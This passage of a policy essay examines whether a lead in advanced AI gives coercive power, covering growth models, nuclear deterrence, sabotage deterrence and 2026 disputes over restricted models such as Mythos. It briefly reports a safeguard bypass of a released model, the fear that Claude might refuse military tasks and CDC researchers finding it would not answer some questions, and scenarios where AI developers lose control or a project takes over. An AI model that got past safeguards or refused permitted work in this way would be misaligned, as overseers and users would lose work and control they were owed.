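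The factors in the table assume a constant doubling time and no copying, neither of which is safe to assume. If monthly doubling stopped after ten months because chips, electricity or new ideas ran short, the leader would have improved about a thousandfold, but the follower would catch up six months later. Copying matters even more, because a follower that could always steal or reproduce the leader's models within two months would never be more than 4 times behind, even with monthly doubling. It is also unclear how much coercive power a 64-fold lead would give, since a model that is 64 times better by some technical measure does not make its holder 64 times better at winning wars or extracting concessions.

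In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models when a lead in AI grows and when it fades. He starts from estimates that AI software currently doubles in effectiveness about every six months, and that automating the research could cut this to one or two months. He then assumes that only half of software progress matters for the general quality of a country's technology, and that only a quarter of the speed-up remains after rivals copy it. Under these assumptions, a fourfold speed-up would widen the technology gap by roughly 70% a year, which is fast by historical standards but much slower than in the table's bottom row.

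A lead can also grow without automated research if wide use of a model generates data that improve it and the improvements bring wider use. In Sytsma's model, the lead grows through this loop when the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which leads in technology and in use erode. If both leads erode at 20% a year, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so two feedbacks of 0.3 each would exceed it, with a product of 0.09. In the simulations, hardware shortages usually interrupted the loop. Of the 2,024 simulations in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years, 96% included self-reinforcing progress in AI.

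Sytsma drew several of the most important numbers in these simulations at random from wide ranges with no historical evidence behind them, so the results are not forecasts. They are more informative about when a follower can still act. Sytsma reran the simulations that had ended in a hundredfold gap, this time with severe restrictions on the leader, such as limits on its chips, starting when the leader's income was already five times the follower's. The restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 12% of the runs with it.

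### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder dominate the world completely. Here the term has a slightly weaker meaning, an advantage that would let its holder keep getting its way against all rivals. Such a holder could often do without coercion. If a country refused its demands, it could disarm that country by what Schelling called brute force, which doesn't depend on the country believing any threat or assurance.

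The best-known argument that AI would give someone such an advantage is *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved fast enough.

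The coalition's ultimatum had failed, so the example supports his claim about force better than it would support a claim about coercion. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the leader could overcome a nuclear deterrent too, by finding even the quietest submarines with better sensors, sabotaging nuclear forces with swarms of mouse-sized drones, and building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, they compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

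Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. Whoever governs the project would decide what its AI systems aim at, assuming people can control them. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might then disarm other military powers without bloodshed, stop anyone else from building a rival, and take control of resources in space. It could choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. The note calls these possibilities speculative and considers a private company the least likely to end up in this position, because its government could watch it and take it over. A government project would have no authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until it shared its model weights.

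### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without threatening anyone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson points out that AGI would let a country use its output to create more labour, which would produce more output. Growth might then speed up as an economy got larger. A simple equation for this is *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size and *k* sets the pace. The growth rate is then proportional to size, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one and its lead widens.

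If two economies of 60 and 40 do not trade or copy from each other, and *k* is 1/600, they grow to 120 and 60 after five years, and the larger one's share of their combined output rises from 60% to 67%. After nine years they are at 600 and 100, and the larger one's share is 86%. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output after ten years, so it can only describe a limited period.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries that produce the rest traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he notes that the United States and its allies are already above half. It would be harder to keep other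 countries from copying the technology. American AI companies would want to sell their services to German factories, for example, and the factories would learn to make the new machines. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Copying might become harder once AI did the research. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argued that a laboratory staffed by AI systems would have no employees for a foreign government to recruit as spies, and expected such a laboratory to be very difficult to hack. This would protect the laboratory's methods, but other countries could still take apart the products it sold.

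Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion worth of factories and machines that could copy themselves every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. He thinks this is unlikely because he expects such machines to take about a year to double at first, and because governments would probably intervene.

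A charter that forbade threats would not prevent any of this, since selling goods and building factories threatens no one, but one that kept the holder out of business might. Davidson's Pre-Training Project, for example, could not sell access or earn monopoly profits, so it would have no obvious way to buy up the world's factories. The danger is greater with a body like MAGIC, which would be expected to automate much of the economy.

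### Nuclear forces as a check

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani argue that nuclear weapons would limit what even a far more advanced country could demand. This limit depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate devastatingly. When both countries have one, the outcome of a dispute depends less on wealth or weapons than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give way on anything Russia considers vital.

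To escape this check, the holder would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, stop the rival's leaders from ordering a launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. AI could help with each, but Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt it would help enough. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and seawater blocks radar. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be disastrous. Countries can also respond cheaply by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, covering roads with netting, or building dummy launchers.

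Cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to help ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. An American missile defence system that might stop North Korea's small arsenal could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and it would not stop Russia's. Even if a missile defence were perfect, a rival could still try to smuggle in a bomb or send one by underwater drone.

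A disarming strike would need a very high chance of destroying each of a rival's weapons. Suppose the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each submarine. This calculation leaves out the rival's launchers, silos and bombers.

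The holder could not learn these odds by practising, because nobody can rehearse sinking a rival's entire submarine fleet. Testing malicious software on the rival's real command network might look like the start of a war, and a simulated network would be only as accurate as the holder's knowledge of a closely guarded system. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply believe an AI system that reported with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. This is a strong objection to relying on such a strike, and it also weakens the coercive threat, because the rival may doubt that the strike would work. The holder could remove part of that doubt by telling the rival each morning where its submarines were. That would prove the holder could find them, but not that it could sink them all within minutes.

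Nuclear deterrence offers limited protection. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although some others have nuclear-armed allies. Even for those nine, deterrence mainly protects vital interests such as territory and the survival of the government. Russia could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a tariff or a suspended subscription, and neither could the United States before 1949, when it was the only nuclear power. Surviving nuclear forces could therefore prevent the AI's holder from gaining a decisive strategic advantage but still leave it with considerable leverage on ordinary matters.

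*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives further reasons to doubt that the first developer to reach AGI would dominate. If AI capability were numbered in levels, a country at level 30 could plausibly dominate one at level 15, but that doesn't mean it could dominate one at level 29. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models or steal the leader's weights. Military strength may depend on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to make. And if AI did improve explosively, its makers would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that none of these points is conclusive. The point about theft, for example, depends on AI companies' security staying as weak as it was in 2025.

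Lalwani concedes that very rapid progress in AI could change the conclusion about nuclear weapons too. Nets and decoys work only if a country has time to deploy them against a method it knows about.

### Would cheaper weapons make a disarming strike possible?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces has protected them more than physical limits have. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would spend only a tenth as much.

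He expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without better robots. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford radar satellites to spot the wakes of submarines, laser satellites to look for the submarines under water, and underwater drones to follow them. It could also put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit to catch any missiles that survived a disarming strike. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which he says might cut the death toll of such a strike from millions to tens of thousands, and that could weaken the moral reluctance to order one. A country able to do all this would have enormous leverage even if it never attacked.

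The tenfold saving is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale supports it with the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development, 21% to 22% on administration and sales, and 31% to 51% on making and launching their products. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the cost of making and launching the products by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale can reply that production includes a good deal of office work, and that components are expensive partly because of the research behind them. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand. But research is a large share of that price because companies make so few of the devices. A country that ordered tens of thousands would already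 have spread the research cost over many units, so AI would save it less on each one.

Even if Pimpale is right about costs, rivals would see the satellites going up for years and could build more launchers, negotiate, or attack the AI programme behind the project. He acknowledges that these responses would work best early on. His argument therefore gives little support to Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of months could be enough. It gives more reason to worry about a monopoly protected by treaty, because a ban on rival AI development would give the holder the years it needed.

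Rivals might also take dangerous steps well before anyone could disarm them. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a country is in its second strike, the less likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A country that feared losing its submarines might automate its warning systems to save a few minutes. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the machine was wrong. An automated system might have no officer to make that judgment, or one who trusted the computer too much. Horowitz is writing about specific military uses of AI, not AGI, and he stresses that there is little evidence yet. But if he is right, a holder that seemed able to disarm its rivals would gain leverage over them and also raise the chance of an accidental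 nuclear war, which would hurt the holder too.

### Sabotaging a project before it dominates

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not think the first country to build superintelligence would get to keep it. They propose a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a country that saw a rival's project approaching superintelligence would disable it, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyber attacks and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres. Every government would expect this, so none would try to build superintelligence on its own.

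If the system worked, it would prevent exclusive control rather than limit what a holder could do with it. But it would have to work before any country gained a decisive advantage, since a country that had one could presumably protect its data centres. It is hard to judge how close a rival is to that point. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with the first Soviet atomic test, which British and American aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. An advance in AI leaves no such trace, and the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models took Washington by surprise.

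Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in MAIM as a way to buy time, but raise several difficulties. Better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the number of computers a project needed, so eventually there might be no large data centre to attack. The threat would not deter anyone unless every government believed it. And if AI projects became good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining option would be missiles, which could start a nuclear war, perhaps over a data centre that turned out to be harmless.

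A monopoly created by treaty would need some exemption from sabotage, or nobody would invest in it. But a complete exemption would remove the members' best means of stopping the monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest keeping its computers within range of the major powers' conventional weapons, which is a version of MAIM with one agreed target. This avoids the problem of finding a hidden project, but only if every copy of the weights stays where the members can destroy it.

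### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

How much AI that improves AI differs from other weapons depends largely on how much it accelerates its own development. Even if AI does most of the work much faster than people could, the remaining work limits how fast the project goes. Suppose AI does 80% of the work on a new model ten times as fast as people could, while the other 20% takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.08 + 0.20, or 28%, of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did half the work instantly, the project would go only twice as fast. The slow part might be running experiments on scarce computers, or people deciding which experiments are worth running.

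In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. If doubling times were four months without AI's help, doubling the pace would cut them to two and increase a six-month lead from a factor of 2.8 to a factor of 8. Naam's analysis of real research tasks supports Anthropic's finding. Neither rules out faster progress later, and the first sign of it might be a jump at one company.

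Most of this evidence comes from AI developers, including Anthropic's measurements of its own work and Naam's data. A company may have reasons to exaggerate, such as attracting investors, or to understate, such as avoiding regulation. It can also be honestly mistaken. In a randomised trial by the research group METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The AI tools of 2026 are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on researchers' impressions of their own speed.

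Competition makes such mistakes easier to catch, because a developer that claims no acceleration while its models improve faster than everyone else's will attract suspicion. A sole holder would have no other developer to be compared with. Unless governments had inspectors on site, they would have to rely on the holder's own figures to judge whether it was approaching a decisive advantage and whether they still had time to stop it.

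## What did the restricted AI models of 2026 show?

Nobody has been the sole holder of a decisive AI capability, but for parts of 2026 a few American companies had cyber models that other companies and governments wanted and could not get. At first the companies decided who got access, and then the US government began deciding for them. The year was far from a controlled test, because no company was the only holder for long and no charter bound any of them. Still, if holding such a model brings broad coercive power, some sign of it should appear in who demanded what from whom that year and what they got.

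### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and kept it off general sale because it thought the model could make large AI-powered cyberattacks more likely. It picked 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, as core members of its Project Glasswing programme and gave access to another 40 unnamed organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. All of these organisations could use the model to look for flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable one. Some of them reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious they were or how many were repaired, but organisations outside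 the programme still had some reason to feel exposed.

Governments had unequal access to the model. Britain's AISI tested it that month. Of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to expertise. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had already tested at least 16 models, while the EU's AI Office had struggled to hire. The EU also had little legal power over Anthropic. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, said the company would have had binding obligations if it had released the model on the European market, but it had not. Neither explanation involves Anthropic seeking anything from the Europeans in return for access.

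Being left out put Europeans at a disadvantage. Germany's agency head thought the availability of such models had large implications for national and European sovereignty, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks. But Europeans had other potential suppliers. Semafor reported that OpenAI offered the EU access to its latest model after Anthropic had denied EU regulators access to Mythos, and that the French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing a similar cybersecurity model with European banks. In the model of concession, Anthropic could then threaten to withhold only the advantage Mythos had over the next best offer.

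Anthropic next proposed admitting roughly 70 more companies, and the White House refused, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. About 50 organisations, including the NSA, already had access. Besides the security risk, officials feared that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more companies without limiting the government's own use. This is a small sign that the state depended on the company for scarce computing power. A company seeking leverage might have offered the government priority in return for a favour, but there is no report that Anthropic did, and the government protected its own access by blocking the expansion.

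Three Japanese banks reportedly got access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The order of events suggests that the American government helped them, and if so, a government could now grant access to Mythos as part of its diplomacy. But Semafor mentions no American demand at the meeting and nothing that Japan gave in return. Anthropic may also have had its own reasons to admit large banks in a friendly country. The case shows influence over who gets access, but calling it coercion would require evidence that somebody had threatened to keep the banks out.

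### The June directive

An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary testing of advanced models, run by the NSA. On 12 June the government used a much stronger power. It sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all access to Fable 5, its general release, and Mythos 5, the restricted version, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company disabled both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

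The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers saw it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments and transfers of model weights, and the government had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Businesses that had built the models into their daily work had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy.

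The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a bypass. Press reports described a more serious bypass that exposed the model's full ability to find new flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria. Anthropic objected to how the government had used its power, but said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

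The restrictions began to loosen on 26 June, when a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and institutions, including many of the largest, would get the model back, according to a source quoted in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic restored international access to Fable 5 on 1 July, with tighter safeguards, after foreign users had been without it for 19 days. During that time Anthropic still had the weights and the computers to run them, but it had lost the power to decide who else got access. For the first two weeks, it could not lawfully let some of its engineers use the models they had helped to build.

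Even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A few weeks earlier, officials had worried about keeping the government's access. The officials who restrict a model may not be the ones who need it.

On the same day that the government partly reversed the ban on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it would delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and begin with a small group of vetted partners, whose details it shared with the authorities. There is no report of a threat against OpenAI, but Anthropic had just lost its two best products overnight, so a request may have been enough. Woodward and Rogoyski add that other leading developers reportedly agreed to let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. If that is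 accurate, the government would gain both of the effects Farrell and Newman describe, the panopticon effect through a list of who defends what with which model and the chokepoint effect through a veto over customers.

OpenAI later limited the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, and by late 2026 it offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. OpenAI's statement of national security principles, published on 8 July, lists cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Germany and the EU agency had therefore each partnered with a rival of Anthropic within three months of Mythos's announcement.

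News broke on 1 December that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to American public-sector security teams through the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. A team must pass Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and meet further conditions. unwire.hk reports that approved customers can also use the model there for work subject to American arms-export rules. Anthropic still sets the verification requirements, but it has been public knowledge since June that the government can overrule the result by letter.

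### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic's dispute with the American military began before Mythos existed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) had used a version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control.

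In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the last two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

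Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, the Department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

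This was a textbook compellent threat, with a specific demand, a deadline and a penalty. It failed, as Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military business. Anthropic told a court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

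The model of concession may explain why Anthropic held out. Anthropic said that giving up the two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", so by its own account it had a great deal to lose by conceding. It could also sue, which made the threatened harm less certain than it looked. The two threats also weakened each other, because a company cannot easily be both so untrustworthy that contractors must avoid it and so essential that the government must compel it to work. The court emphasized this contradiction, and also noted that the Department kept negotiating after the ban, telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

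Trump's announcement accused Anthropic of coercing the Department by trying to "STRONG-ARM" it into obeying the company's terms of service. The accusation has some basis, because the Department had come to rely on Claude, and a supplier can exploit that kind of reliance. But it was the Department that wanted to change the terms, and Anthropic offered to help it leave rather than threatening to cut it off. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limits. Once the Department was running Claude Gov, Anthropic could not see how the model was used and had to rely on the Department to keep to the terms. Anthropic therefore had even less control over use than the defenders of custody would expect a holder to have.

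The judges who have examined the dispute disagree about how much control Anthropic still had. By 27 August the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. That day the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and broken the statute behind one of two designations. The court issued a permanent injunction against that designation and the related actions of other agencies.

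Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and cited the Centers for Disease Control, whose researchers had found that Claude would not answer some of their questions. The court in California had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malice on Anthropic's part. The dissenting judge would have required it.

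The majority also relied on Anthropic's role in making the model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court found it enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory push updates to it. A company that cannot access or change a deployed model may still have shaped what the model will refuse to do. The four senses of control leave out this influence, and nobody who buys a model from someone else can entirely escape it. Anthropic gained nothing from this influence in the dispute, though, and it became the government's reason for excluding the company.

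After the two rulings, the Department can exclude Anthropic's products from defence contracts, but the California injunction still protects the company against the broader measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

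The Department found that it could replace Claude, though not quickly. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. That was about seven months after the ban, so a supplier that wanted to exploit the Department's dependence would have had at most seven months to do so. It would also have had to be willing to withdraw a product the military was using in the war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute.

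### Would a state tolerate a private holder?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, drew a general conclusion from the dispute. Anthropic's leaders say AI will be immensely powerful and have compared it to nuclear weapons. If they are right, Thompson argued, no state will let a private company hold such power and reserve the right to decide how the state may use it. The company will have to accept a subordinate place, or the state will break it. His claim is mainly about power and does not depend on whether a court would approve.

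Officials made a similar point on principle. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made a more careful version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on, because commanders then cannot be certain what will work when they need it.

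Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, agreed that the Department was free to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else. But he objected to punishing a company for declining to sell on the government's terms. He argued that a government that can do this to Anthropic can do it to any firm, and that private property then means little. Ball, the Foundation for American Innovation and others filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. So did groups of retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

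Thayer and Ball agree that Anthropic could say no and that the Department could take its business elsewhere, but they disagree about whether switching suppliers would have been enough. If Claude might be unnoticed in a contractor's product and refuse an order in battle, the Department has a reason to keep it out of contractors' military work too. That reason does not extend to a contractor's unrelated office software, which Hegseth's original ban would have covered.

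In October, seventeen former national security officials called the designation politically motivated and said the Department had announced its decision before doing the required review. They warned that developers would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Department disliked could get them blacklisted. They also pointed out that the Department still wanted Mythos, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggested that, under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a cloud company might also count as a supply chain risk if it warned a government customer that it would cut off service over unpaid bills.

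These replies are strong on whether the government should have acted as it did, but they do not refute Thompson's prediction, because a state can act unlawfully or unwisely. OpenAI is better evidence against him. It states in its principles that its contracts with the Department allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. These sound very like the two limits that got Anthropic blacklisted, yet the Department kept OpenAI as a supplier. The wording may leave the military more room than it appears to, or OpenAI may have caused less trouble by saying that companies should help to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Either way, the state tolerated a private company that stated limits and deferred to it. Thompson could fairly reply that this deference is what he meant by a subordinate place.

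If Thompson is right, a private company could not use a decisive capability to coerce its own government for long. But the government that subdued the company would then have the capability itself, and the company's foreign customers would be dealing with a state instead of a supplier. No government has that kind of power over an international body like MAGIC, so only whatever force its members kept for themselves could restrain it in the same way.

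### Demands, threats and concessions

The year's main episodes look quite different once they are sorted by who asked for what.

| Episode | Demand | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic picks Project Glasswing's members | None reported | None reported | Outsiders depend on Anthropic's choices |
| Anthropic denies EU regulators Mythos | None reported | None reported | OpenAI offers the EU its own model |
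| White House opposes 70 more users | Do not admit them | None reported | Anthropic apparently holds back |
| Japanese banks get Mythos | None reported | None reported | Access, probably with American help |
| June directive | Suspend access for foreign nationals | Legal penalties | Anthropic complies and disables the models for everyone |
| OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 | Limit the launch | None reported | OpenAI complies |
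| Department of War and Anthropic | Accept "all lawful uses" | Blacklisting or compulsion | Anthropic refuses and the government punishes it |

Nobody has documented a case in which the holder of a restricted model, or the state behind it, used access to the model to win a concession on an unrelated matter. The American government made every demand in the table, and all of the demands were about AI models. Hegseth came nearest to broad pressure when he punished Anthropic by banning contractors' unrelated business with it, but his demand was still about how the military could use Claude.

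The absence of any such case is only mild evidence for the defenders, because the holders were not in a position to try. By May GPT-5.5 had followed Mythos Preview in finishing AISI's simulated company network, and by July even an open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K3, had finished it once in ten attempts, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. When Anthropic protested against the June directive, it mainly argued that other public models could do what had alarmed the government. At the end of November, it estimated that American developers were often only a few months apart and that the leading Chinese ones were six to 12 months behind it, according to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*. A government that could not get Mythos in April therefore had good reason to wait a few weeks rather than change a trade policy to gain access.

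Access to the model was also never fully exclusive, since more than 50 organisations could use it and a British government institute had tested it. And like Truman, the people in charge may have refrained from coercion for reasons of character or interest that another holder would not share. Anthropic was a young company that wanted customers, investors and a reputation for safety, and it would have lost all three by extorting a foreign ministry.

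Some deals could also have stayed private. If Japan, for example, had softened its position on another issue to get its banks admitted, neither side would have wanted to publicize it. Governments might also have held back criticism of Washington, hoping to stay on the list of trusted partners, and this would have left no record. These possibilities deserve some weight, but mostly in the cases involving allies, because Anthropic's bitter dispute with the Department went through two courts and left an unusually full record.

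The clearest result of the year was that the American government had more coercive power than the company that developed the restricted model. Anthropic built the model, held the weights and chose the first users, but its only leverage was to refuse to sell. It gained customers and some influence, which it might have had anyway, and lost its military contracts and, for a time, control of its own products. The government did not build the models, yet by July it could withdraw them worldwide, decide which partners to exempt and ask a rival developer to restrict its next launch. It had these powers because Anthropic's people, offices and contracts were subject to American law.

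The restrictions hurt the US government. Parts of the NSA went without Mythos, the military spent months replacing a model it had praised, and allies learned not to rely on American access. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. He was describing a new dependence on Washington, and the June directive had shown that Washington could cut off access. There is no report that Washington asked any foreign government for anything before it restored access on 1 July.

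## Have earlier custodians been kept from using what they held?

For two weeks in June 2026, Anthropic held the weights of its best models but could not lawfully let some of its own engineers run them. Defenders of a confined monopoly would deliberately create such a separation, so that the body guarding a dangerous capability could not use it. Four earlier custodians were under some version of it. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) kept atomic bombs apart from the armed forces, Ukraine inherited Soviet warheads that it could not launch, two laboratories keep the last declared stocks of smallpox virus, and the Belgian cooperative SWIFT carries payment messages between banks. The strength of each separation depended on who could have used what was held, what stood in the way, and how long that obstacle would have lasted.

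### Civilian custody of the bomb

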